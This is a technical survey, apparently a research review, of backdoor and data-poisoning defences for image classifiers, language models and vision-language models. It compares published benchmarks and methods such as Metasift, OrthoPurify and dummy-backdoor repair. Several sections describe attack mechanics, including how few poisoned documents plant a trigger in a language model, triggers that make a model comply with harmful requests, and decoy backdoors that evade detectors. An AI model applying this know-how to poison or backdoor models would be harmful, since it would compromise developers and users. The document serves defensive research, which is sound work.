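| Traffic signs, full | 96.0% | 99.4% | Neural Cleanse |
| Traffic signs, INT8 | 96.0% | 99.4% | None |
| Traffic signs, INT4 | 95.6% | 99.3% | Neural Cleanse |

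Four of the five defences that Pandey and Ye tested had already failed at full precision, so their finding that INT8 defeated all five rests on Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that an unusually small trigger can make the model predict. On CIFAR-10 at full precision, the trigger for the target class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. At INT8, the size was 27.9 for every class.

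Pandey and Ye think rounding distorts the loss so much that the search gives the same result for each class. Identical results could also mean that the software passed no useful gradients through the quantised network. In that case, the problem would be running this kind of search on an INT8 model, and the backdoor would be no better hidden than before.

Pandey and Ye's advice to run defences before quantising is sensible, but it is not enough for backdoors that appear only after quantisation. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports that these leave no detectable anomaly beforehand. Logit-Margin Repulsion did remove three backdoors that compression would have activated, so repairing a full-precision model can work even when checking it finds nothing. Pandey and Ye did not quantise any repaired models, so their study does not show whether quantisation could bring back an ordinary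 backdoor that a defence had removed.

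## A joint test of published defences on four architectures

Most comparisons so far come from researchers promoting their own methods. In November 2025, Abad and colleagues instead tested 16 published defences under the same conditions. Four of these researchers had helped develop one of the 16, a detection method called BAN, but it plays little part in the results. The study covers a wider range of data than any other direct comparison, from handwritten digits to more than a million photographs. BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, includes more runs (11,492), but its largest dataset is Tiny ImageNet.

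### What 183 papers had tested

Abad and colleagues first read 183 papers on backdoor defences, almost all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences were post-training, 33% were training-time, and few filtered the data before training.

About 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that these papers used only those two datasets, but they omit "only" in their introduction. The version without "only" is more likely to be correct, because they also report that most papers used three datasets. About 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

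Around 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and about 5% reported running time. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, while 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR means little without clean accuracy, because a defence can lower it by ruining the network.

### Sixteen defences and five attacks

The experiments used MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. Three of the networks were convolutional (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121), and the fourth was a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses a faint pattern computed to mislead a network on almost any image. Abad and colleagues poisoned 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data and ran every defence with the default settings in its published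 code. They made over 3,000 runs.

The defences included ABL, the proactive defensive backdoor (PDB), neural attention distillation (NAD) and I-BAU. Among the others were three that take different approaches:

- Trap and Replace steers the backdoor into a small part of the network during training, then replaces that part.
- Spectral Signatures removes training images whose internal signals are outliers.
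- BadExpert leaves the network alone and screens incoming images for triggers.

Some of the attacks barely worked even without a defence. AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time on ImageNet-1K and less than 6% on MNIST. WaNet succeeded only 34% to 48% of the time on CIFAR-100, so a defence that leaves its success rate there at 40% may have done nothing.

### PDB and NAD on the smaller datasets

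On MNIST, PDB and NAD kept clean accuracy between about 92% and 99% and left an ASR of about 10% to 18% against BadNets, Blended and WaNet. An ASR near 10% probably means the backdoor was gone. Without poisoned data, the ASR was typically about 0.6% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, close to one divided by the number of classes. This suggests that the ASR calculation includes images from the target class, so a clean network would score about 10% on MNIST.

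The table shows CIFAR-100 results averaged over the attacks and architectures. Unpoisoned networks with no defence averaged just under 80% clean accuracy.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned | ASR, 0.5% poisoned | ASR, 1% | ASR, 5% | ASR, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 64.8% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.2% | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
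| I-BAU | 40.2% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Metasift | 12.3% | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 57.9% | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| BadExpert | 82.1% | 66.8% | 73.9% | 87.9% | 98.7% |

Abad and colleagues consider PDB and NAD the best overall on the two smaller datasets. Trap and Replace had a lower ASR on CIFAR-100 but reduced accuracy by about nine more points at 1% poisoning. None of these results is good enough for a product that attackers might target.

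The averages hide large differences between triggers. PDB and NAD reduced the ASR to 1% or less for simple triggers such as the BadNets patch, so other attacks must have succeeded quite often to raise the averages above 20%. Narcissus was especially hard to stop. Trap and Replace left Narcissus with an ASR of about 22% at 53% accuracy, and the methods that lowered the ASR further reduced accuracy to single digits. Even BadNets, one of the oldest attacks, kept an ASR of 93.8% against incompatibility clustering.

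### More poison does not always mean a higher ASR

PDB and NAD did better at 5% poisoning than at 1%, which seems odd. Much of the improvement may come from averaging over different attacks. The averages at 5% and 20% leave out Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks, because it is a clean-label attack and so can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100.

For NAD, the effect may also be real. Wu and colleagues found that methods based on fine-tuning often left the highest ASR at medium poisoning rates. In one of their examples, a network poisoned at 5% already classified 99% of the clean tuning images correctly, compared with 92% for one poisoned at 10%. Fine-tuning changed the second network more because it made more errors on those images.

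Defences that sort the training data usually get worse as poisoning increases, because they miss more poisoned images. Wu and colleagues saw this with several methods, including the decoupling-based defence (DBD). ABL can instead get better. When they used the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, the 500 images that ABL isolated were all clean at 5% poisoning and all poisoned at 10%.

### Convolutional networks and the vision transformer

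Several defences did worse on the transformer, ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. On MNIST, many defences preserved accuracy on all three convolutional networks but lost a lot of it on ViT-B/16.

The gap on CIFAR-100 probably exists because researchers developed most of these methods, and chose their default settings, on convolutional networks. ResNets were by far the most common networks in the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed. Stronger attacks do not explain the gap, because the undefended ASR, averaged over the five attacks, was similar for ViT-B/16 (77%) and DenseNet-121 (75%).

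Abad and colleagues also tested how well Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN detect backdoors. On average, detection worked slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. The three methods detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors on several architectures but failed to detect Narcissus.

### Only one defence worked on ImageNet-1K

Without a defence, networks trained on poisoned ImageNet-1K data averaged about 71% clean accuracy. The average ASR was 81% for BadNets, 88% for Blended and 54% for WaNet. The table gives the results for each defence at 1% poisoning.

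| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| BadExpert | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| Trap and Replace | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| NAD | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| ABL | 0.1% | 0.0% |

PDB is missing because its runs did not finish. The averages leave out failed runs, which may be why BadExpert appears more accurate than no defence.

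Random guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve an accuracy of 0.1%. NAD's ASR of 50% probably means that each of its networks gave every image the same label, which in half of the networks happened to be the attacker's target. ABL's ASR of zero is no better, because a network that can't classify images is useless.

Metasift was the only method to combine high accuracy with a low ASR. Its clean accuracy ranged from roughly 66% to 80% across the four architectures, and its average ASR stayed below 1.5% even with 20% of the data poisoned. However, it was one of the worst methods on CIFAR-100.

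### How Metasift chooses clean images

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, designed Metasift to find a small set of clean images inside a poisoned dataset, mainly for other defences to use. The set has to be very pure. When they gave I-BAU 1,000 clean images of traffic signs to repair a BadNets network, the ASR afterwards was 12.58%. When eight of the 1,000 images were poisoned, it was 81.82%. A random selection of 1,000 images from a dataset with 1% poisoning would contain about ten poisoned images.

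People are not reliable enough to sort poisoned images from clean ones. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from data-labelling companies and asked each to check 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which were poisoned. On average, the experts missed 10.8% of the poisoned images that had both a trigger and a false label. They missed over 86% of the poisoned images with correct labels, which is barely better than chance.

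Metasift relies on the fact that a network trained only on clean images does badly on poisoned ones. It looks for the set of images B that maximises

the sum of L(θ_B, z) over all images z outside B,

where L is the loss and θ_B is the network that results from training on B. The set B must contain at least half of the data.

Suppose a dataset has 80 real aeroplanes and 20 patched frogs, all labelled "aeroplane", along with many correctly labelled frogs. If B contains only clean images, the network will classify the patched frogs as frogs. It might give the label "aeroplane" a probability of 1%, a loss of 4.6 per image. If B instead includes the patched frogs and leaves out 20 real aeroplanes, the network might give those aeroplanes a probability of 90%, a loss of 0.1 per image. The first split has the higher total loss, so Metasift would select it.

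Trying every possible split would take far too long, so Metasift approximates the search:

1. Train a classifier on all the data for one epoch.
2. Go through the data once more in small batches. A second, very small network gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss. Training adjusts this network so that images with low weights have high losses, and trains the classifier mostly on images with high weights.
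3. Repeat the process with different random seeds to get five pairs of networks.
4. Have each pair weigh a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image, then average the five weights.
5. Keep the same number of top-weighted images from each class.

In tests of 12 kinds of poisoning on CIFAR-10, Metasift selected 1,000 images each time, none of them poisoned. This took about 500 seconds, compared with 5,411 seconds to train an ordinary network on the dataset. Larger selections are riskier. On traffic signs, Metasift could select about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data, before it began to include Narcissus images in larger numbers.

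### Why the ImageNet result is hard to explain

Metasift probably does poorly on CIFAR-100 because poisoned images make up so much of the target class. In Zeng and colleagues' tests with a single target class, they made up at most a third of it. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so a dirty-label attack at 1% adds as many poisoned images to the target class as there are real ones, and an attack at 20% adds 10,000. Metasift still has to pick its usual number of images from that class, so it is likely to pick poisoned ones. A small selection would also explain the accuracy of about 12%, since 1,000 images would be only ten per class.

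With Metasift, the ASR on ImageNet-1K was 0.1%, although by the same reasoning the defence should have failed. Each class has about 1,300 images, and a 0.5% attack adds about 6,400 to the target class, so poisoned images would outnumber the real ones by about five to one.

The networks may have started with weights already trained on clean ImageNet data. A short period of training on a few selected images would then keep accuracy high and give the network little chance to learn the trigger. This would also fit the clean accuracy, which stayed between 70.8% and 71.1% at every poisoning rate. If so, the result is due more to the starting weights than to the sifting, and a trainer who already has a trustworthy network for the same task has little need for sifting. Abad and colleagues do not explain why the results differed between the two datasets, so it would be unwise to choose Metasift for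 a large project on this evidence alone.

Zeng and colleagues' own tests don't settle this question. The researchers thought sifting the full dataset at once would take too much computation, so they tested three random groups of ten classes, which took about ten minutes each. At that speed, sifting all 1,000 classes in groups of ten would take about 17 hours on one graphics card, though several cards could share the work.

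Using the selected images for repair, as Zeng and colleagues intended, also has a drawback. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* found that repair with images carefully filtered from the original training set preserves accuracy but may not remove the backdoor. It proposes altering the clean images to fit what the backdoored network has learned.

### Running times and repeated runs

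The 2,798 successful runs, not counting Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each. PDB, incompatibility clustering and a method called AIBD did not finish within ten hours and are missing from the ImageNet-1K results. Some other runs on that dataset failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory.

The ten-hour limit is hard on PDB, which took about twice as long as ordinary training in its inventors' experiments. Training a network on ImageNet-1K can itself take many hours. An organisation that can afford to train such a network once could probably afford PDB, but such a limit matters to a small team that rents its hardware.

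Running time can also depend on whether the network has a backdoor. Some defences were faster on clean networks than on backdoored ones and others were slower, while Spectral Signatures took about as long on both. Timing a defence on a clean network may therefore give a poor estimate of how long it takes on a backdoored one.

Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets at 0.5% poisoning on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Most defences had stable clean accuracy, but more than half had an ASR that varied widely. Differences of a few points in the main results, such as those between PDB and NAD, are therefore too small to rank the methods.

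They also scored how consistent each defence was across datasets. For each experiment, a defence's score is the average distance between its ASR on each dataset and its mean ASR across all of them, so lower is better. If the ASR is 10%, 20% and 60% on three datasets, the mean is 30%, the distances are 20, 10 and 30 points, and the score is 20.

Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the lowest scores, but the measure does not include clean accuracy. I-BAU was consistent partly because it ruined the network's accuracy on ImageNet-1K, which kept the ASR low. Trap and Replace also lost most of its accuracy there. Abad and colleagues' plot shows 12% to 15%, although they describe it as nearly zero. PDB had no ImageNet-1K results to compare.

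### What default settings can and cannot show

Abad and colleagues used default settings because they considered this the only fair and realistic choice, but they accept that it probably understates how well some defences work. The choice matters most on ImageNet-1K, where a defender would notice that a repaired network had an accuracy of 0.1% and try a lower learning rate. Min and colleagues made a similar change, cutting Feature Shift Tuning's learning rate to a tenth for larger datasets. NAD's collapse therefore shows only that its default settings do not carry over to ImageNet-1K, and NAD could still work there with other settings.

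A high ASR is a more serious failure because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure it. Spectral Signatures and BadExpert often kept accuracy fairly high on CIFAR-100 while leaving the backdoor in place, so an ordinary accuracy test would give a defender no reason to adjust them.

The experiments covered only images and only 16 of the 183 defences. They left out Feature Shift Tuning (FST), FT-SAM, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and DBD, so they did not directly test Min and colleagues' claim that improved fine-tuning is the practical choice. NAD and I-BAU are the closest substitutes among the defences tested. NAD roughly matched PDB on CIFAR-100 without requiring control of training or a trigger stamped on every input, which is mildly encouraging for fine-tuning.

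In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that ANP worked very well on three datasets of small images but much less well on Tiny ImageNet. This fits a wider pattern of defences weakening as datasets grow.

### A joint test of repairs in 2026

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared six post-training repairs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs: plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3, which pushes the weights away from their backdoored values. Each repair used 5% of the training set as clean data. The researchers saved several versions of each repaired network, rather than relying on one default setting, and kept the most accurate one with an ASR of at most 10%. A real defender can't measure the ASR, so these results are closer to the best each method can do.

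The table shows how clean accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the repairs removed a BadNets backdoor from three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Repair | ResNet-18 | PreActResNet18 | VGG19-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −0.58 | −0.25 | −1.27 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.55 | −0.08 | +0.35 |
| NAD | −8.98 | −0.49 | −2.42 |
| ANP | −1.91 | −0.45 | −0.48 |
| I-BAU | −4.60 | −3.91 | −2.62 |
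| D3 | −7.72 | −6.64 | +0.92 |

NAD's accuracy loss was 18 times as large on ResNet-18 as on PreActResNet18, although the two designs are closely related. Architecture can therefore strongly affect the results even of methods that run on any network.

The architecture also affected whether a repair worked at all. Against an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, plain fine-tuning and NAD never brought the ASR down to 10% on ResNet-18 or PreActResNet18. Both succeeded on VGG19-BN, where I-BAU failed.

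Average accuracy can also hide serious damage to one class. When ANP removed the BadNets backdoor from ResNet-18, overall accuracy fell by less than two points, but accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52. With 100 classes, a loss that large lowers the average by only about half a point.

Song and colleagues tested FST separately against two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, using 2% of the training set as clean data. After FST, the ASR was 0.36% for the label-consistent attack and 1.70% for SIG. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases, and no class lost more than three. This is good independent support for FST, but it covers only two attacks and one small dataset.

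Song and colleagues included no training-time defences. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, also from 2026, compares ABL, DBD and PDB with NAD and fine-pruning, but it does so to promote its own training-time method, and it leaves out FST. None of these joint tests compares FST with DBD or PDB on the same poisoned data, which is the comparison most needed to assess Min and colleagues' claim.

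## Defences for language models and vision-language models

Most of the tests so far used image classifiers that a laboratory can retrain in minutes or hours. Large language models cost far more to train. A developer pretrains the model on billions of words, mostly from the public web, then fine-tunes it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Few defenders can afford to repeat the pretraining, so most download a finished model and fine-tune it, or rent one.

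### How many documents an attacker needs

Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed share of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and repeated each setup with three random seeds, training 72 models in total.

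A poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and in those cases perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The table shows what share of the training data those 250 documents made up. The last column gives the number of documents of the same average length (1,680 tokens) that would make up 0.1% of the data, the rate assumed in an earlier study of pretraining.

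| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in 0.1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The poisoning rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger when datasets differ greatly in size. The rates of 1% to 10% common in tests on image classifiers are also unrealistic here, since 1% of the largest training set would be about 1.5 million documents. Size is also a problem for defences that set aside a fixed share of the data. If a trainer isolated 1% of the largest dataset, as ABL does with images, at most 420,000 of the 2.6 billion isolated tokens (0.016%) could be poisoned, so the model would mostly unlearn clean text.

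The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They summarised the ASR with the formula

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. For an ASR of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number hardly changes, while the poisoning rate falls from 3% to 0.034%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

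The learning rate made more difference than the amount of clean data. On GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time at the highest learning-rate multiplier tested, and 90 examples at the lowest. This 4.5-fold increase is similar to what Mithridates achieved on small models, and it came from a setting that the service's customers could change themselves.

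These experiments leave some doubt about the largest models, because the biggest one tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may take more poisoned data to teach.

### Does further training remove the backdoor?

Clean training can weaken a backdoor, but it may take a lot of data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. By comparison, repairing an image classifier typically uses a few thousand images at most.

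Training directly against the attacker's behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the ASR to below 30%. A real defender would first have to guess that the backdoor involved German.

The influential earlier paper *Sleeper Agents* (2024) was less encouraging. It found, as Souly and colleagues recount, that backdoors fine-tuned into a model from Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training. They survived best in larger models and in models trained with hidden step-by-step reasoning. Those backdoors did not come from pretraining data, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic safety training. It is therefore still unclear how often a backdoor from poisoned web text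 would reach the finished product.

### OrthoPurify

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. An encoder turns the picture into features, an adapter converts the features into input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. Developers often train only the adapter for a new task, so an attacker who poisons the task's training data can put a backdoor in the adapter.

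OrthoPurify looks for the backdoor in the difference between the tuned adapter and its published, pretrained version:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_pretrained.

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the group that invented Logit-Margin Repulsion) used singular value decomposition to split this change into separate directions, ordered by size. They compared the five largest directions in a backdoored adapter with those in a cleanly tuned one. Most of the backdoored adapter's directions were within 30° of a clean one, but under all six attacks, one was more than 70° from any direction in the clean adapter.

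A defender does not have a cleanly tuned adapter for comparison, so OrthoPurify makes a rough one:

1. Tune the pretrained adapter on 64 clean examples for eight steps.
2. For every weight matrix, find the ten largest directions of change in the suspect adapter and in the rough clean one.
3. Match the two groups as closely as possible, and mark each suspect direction that is still more than 50° from its match.
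4. Remove the suspect adapter's change along the marked directions.

If the columns of D are the marked directions, the last step is

W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW·D·Dᵀ.

Suppose a layer has three inputs. Poisoned tuning changed its weights along the first and third inputs, and clean tuning changed them along the first and second. The first direction is common to both, while the third is at 90° to both directions that clean tuning changed. If poisoned tuning changed the three weights leading to one neuron by (0.6, 0, 0.3), OrthoPurify keeps (0.6, 0, 0), which returns the third weight to its pretrained value. In a real adapter, each direction mixes many inputs.

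Eight steps of tuning are too few to produce a good adapter, but they are enough for OrthoPurify, which needs only the directions. After two steps, the marked directions were already almost the same as those found with a fully tuned clean adapter.

A control experiment supports the explanation. For the BadNets patch, OrthoPurify removed three of the ten directions and the ASR fell to 0%. Removing three of the ten at random left an average ASR of 70.7%, and removing the three that best matched clean tuning left 83.79%. Yang and colleagues say that a backdoor takes over a small number of directions, but this slightly understates the number, since OrthoPurify removed seven of the ten for one attack.

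### What OrthoPurify costs and how well it works

Yang and colleagues compared the overhead of five repairs for a BadNets backdoor in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. ANP prunes neurons that are sensitive to small weight changes, and CLP prunes channels with unusually large weights.

| Method | Clean examples | ASR after repair | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 1,000 | 98.44% | 1,521 seconds |
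| Fine-pruning | 1,000 | 0.59% | 1,766 seconds |
| ANP | 500 | 74.2% | 9,367 seconds |
| CLP | 0 | 59.77% | None (runs on a CPU) |
| OrthoPurify | 64 | 0% | 46 seconds |

These figures come from the paper that introduced OrthoPurify and cover a single attack. The methods that retrain the adapter also ran on two graphics cards, while OrthoPurify ran on one. Much of the saving comes from processing fewer examples. Clean fine-tuning went through 1,000 examples twice, whereas OrthoPurify used 128 in total, in eight steps of 16 examples each.

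On this evidence, fine-pruning looks almost as effective as OrthoPurify, though slower. The gap in effectiveness is much bigger for the other attacks. The next table gives the ASR on the same model when it writes captions for photographs. The attacks TrojVLM and VLOOD, designed for vision-language models, insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption.

| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | OrthoPurify |
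|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 98.44% | 0.59% | 74.20% | 59.77% | 0% |
| Blended | 97.85% | 93.16% | 86.91% | 86.00% | 51.76% | 0% |
| WaNet | 98.63% | 96.29% | 52.34% | 81.60% | 26.17% | 0% |
| SSBA | 98.44% | 83.59% | 16.99% | 8.80% | 2.93% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 100% | 96.09% | 3.71% | 44.80% | 50.59% | 0% |
| VLOOD | 81.64% | 28.32% | 0.78% | 25.20% | 0.98% | 0% |

OrthoPurify also reached 0% on a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and on a question-answering task. Clean fine-tuning sometimes removed the backdoor there, but it made the model much less accurate. On Qwen3-VL, it cut the ASR for Blended to 0.20%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 83.56% to 8.66%.

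Yang and colleagues may have weakened the pruning methods in their implementation. They ran ANP with weight changes of at most 0.012, compared with 0.4 in the original paper's main tests on image classifiers. They also replaced CLP's measure of a channel's weights with a simpler one. Both methods failed completely on Qwen3-VL, which could be due to these choices as much as to the architecture. The comparison leaves out FT-SAM and Feature Shift Tuning, so it provides little evidence about improved fine-tuning.

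OrthoPurify usually preserved ordinary performance, but accuracy fell from 70.18% to 61.39% in one question-answering test. It did little harm to adapters with no backdoor, so an owner could apply it without evidence of an attack. In the main tests, Yang and colleagues poisoned 10% to 30% of 3,000 training examples, and they report similar results when they varied the poisoning rate.

Yang and colleagues also tested OrthoPurify against an attacker who knows the method and penalises any change outside the directions of clean tuning. OrthoPurify removed the backdoor when the penalty was weak, and a strong penalty stopped the backdoor from forming at all. However, the defender in this test lowered the threshold from 50° to 20°. They suggest always using the lowest threshold that preserves performance, so that the defender would not need to know about the attack.

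When the repaired models were poisoned again, about 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR in those repaired with fine-pruning or CLP. The backdoor returned more slowly after OrthoPurify. The test did not include a model that never had a backdoor, so it is hard to say how much of the original backdoor remained after OrthoPurify.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Training-time defences can be practical for language models despite the cost of pretraining, because many organisations only fine-tune. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for use during or after fine-tuning. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same internal mechanisms, removing the planted one should weaken the original.

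To check whether they do, Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger t changes the signals h in a given layer:

change(t) = mean over prompts x of [ h(x with t) − h(x) ].

They compared the changes for two triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when both push the signals in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. All the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind, such as two inserted words, scored 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different kinds, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean writing style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8.

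In the training-time version, the defender mixes 200 examples of the dummy backdoor into the training data. Each example pairs a harmful request containing the trigger word "BadMagic" with a harmful answer. The defender also includes some harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, to help keep the model safe. After training, the defender tunes the model on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic" and get a refusal. A defender who receives a finished model does the same in two short rounds of tuning, the first to plant the dummy backdoor and the second to remove it.

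The attacker's data contained 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 ordinary ones. The table shows average results over three unknown backdoors, triggered by a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The quality score is another model's rating out of 10 for ordinary answers.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended during training | ASR, defended afterwards | Quality, no defence | Quality, defended during training | Quality, defended afterwards |
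|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 5.18 | 5.56 | 5.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.5% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 5.14 | 5.54 | 5.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 4.60 | 4.61 | 4.08 |

The two versions removed the backdoors about equally well. Across all nine tests, the unknown trigger still worked on 11 of 891 prompts after the training-time defence and on 16 after the post-training one. Each result comes from a single run, so that difference means little. The training-time version gave higher quality on all three models. The post-training version lowered Mistral's quality score by about 11%, although Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of quality.

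Someone who downloads a model therefore loses little by waiting until then to defend it. The repair took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. Simpler repairs did much worse on Llama. Fine-tuning it on ordinary refusals left an attack success rate of 24% to 88%. Pruning half of the weights added in fine-tuning left a rate of 71% to 92%, and storing the weights in 4 bits left 69% to 88%.

Iwahana and colleagues did not test training a model on the refusals to "BadMagic" without first planting the dummy backdoor, so it is unclear how much the backdoor adds beyond training the model to refuse harmful requests that contain a strange word.

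The defender also has to know what the attacker wants. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it answer harmful requests, the unknown one often still worked after the dummy was removed. Its ASR fell from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% on Qwen, and rose slightly on Mistral. A defender could plant several dummies for different aims, but there is no obvious limit to what an attacker might want from a language model.

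Iwahana and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows about the defence. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) found in *Backdoor in the Loop* that an attacker can plant a weak decoy backdoor in a search model and then remove it, so that detectors pick up fewer signs of the original backdoor, which keeps working. Removing a planted backdoor therefore does not prove that the original is gone.

### Patronus and backdoors that survive a new task

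Some attackers publish a pretrained language model with a backdoor meant to survive fine-tuning on any task. A trigger word pushes the model's representation of a text, the list of numbers that summarises it, towards a fixed value. The user's fine-tuning then links that value to one of the task's labels.

Patronus, by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, searches for such words. It starts with several random candidates and inserts each into ordinary sentences. A good candidate moves the representations far from those of the clean sentences and makes them resemble one another. Words cannot be adjusted gradually like pixels, so Patronus estimates how much the search loss L would change if it replaced candidate t with another word w:

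estimated change = (e_w − e_t) · ∇L,

where e is a word's list of input values and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e_t. It picks the word with the lowest result and repeats the process. The defender can then block inputs that contain the words it finds, or train the model to treat sentences with and without them alike.

On BERT, a widely used model for classifying text, one attack still had an average ASR of 90.3% after ordinary fine-tuning for nine tasks. Fine-pruning reduced it to 54.0%, and Patronus reduced it to 9.7%, slightly below the 11.5% on models without a backdoor. Fine-tuning for a new task had removed most of the backdoor from Sha and colleagues' image encoder, but the attacks on BERT were built to survive it.

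Patronus's most thorough search took about 25 minutes to an hour per model, and a faster version took four to ten minutes. The thorough search found 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers, which was enough for the repair, probably because all the triggers push the representations in similar ways. Patronus has more difficulty when the trigger is a writing style, because there is no single word to find. Zhao and colleagues argue that a separate check could spot such inputs because they are unnaturally uniform.

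### DiSP and the limits of clean data

DiSP relies on how masked-diffusion models generate text. Most language models write one token after another, but these models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Because they are trained to work with blanks, they can also process images with missing parts.

Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, first train a model on the suspect data, backdoor and all. For each piece i of a training image, they estimate how much the model's first predictions would change if a blank replaced it:

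score = ½ × Δeᵢᵀ Jᵢᵀ F Jᵢ Δeᵢ.

Here Δeᵢ is the change in the piece's features, Jᵢ describes how the model's outputs respond to that change, and F weights the outputs by their probabilities. A trigger tends to dominate the first predictions, so its pieces score highly. DiSP blanks out the top 30% to 50% of pieces and has the model write a new answer for every training example. It then fine-tunes the model on the original pictures with the new answers, so the model learns to respond normally to the trigger.

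On LLaDA-V, a model of this type, DiSP reduced the ASR of three backdoors from at least 92.5% to at most 1%, with little change in ordinary performance. In the default setting, the attacker poisoned 20% of the data. Pruning was inconsistent, leaving an ASR of 82% for a backdoor that made the model refuse to answer and 15% for one that inserted a phrase.

Wan and colleagues also tested what they consider the best case for data filtering, in which the defender finds and removes every poisoned example and then retrains. On LLaDA-V, the ASR was still between 74.5% and 95%. They must have retrained from the backdoored model, because a model tuned only on clean data from the start had an ASR of 0%. The result is therefore another failure of clean fine-tuning. A trainer who could identify all the poisoned examples would do better to start again from the original model.

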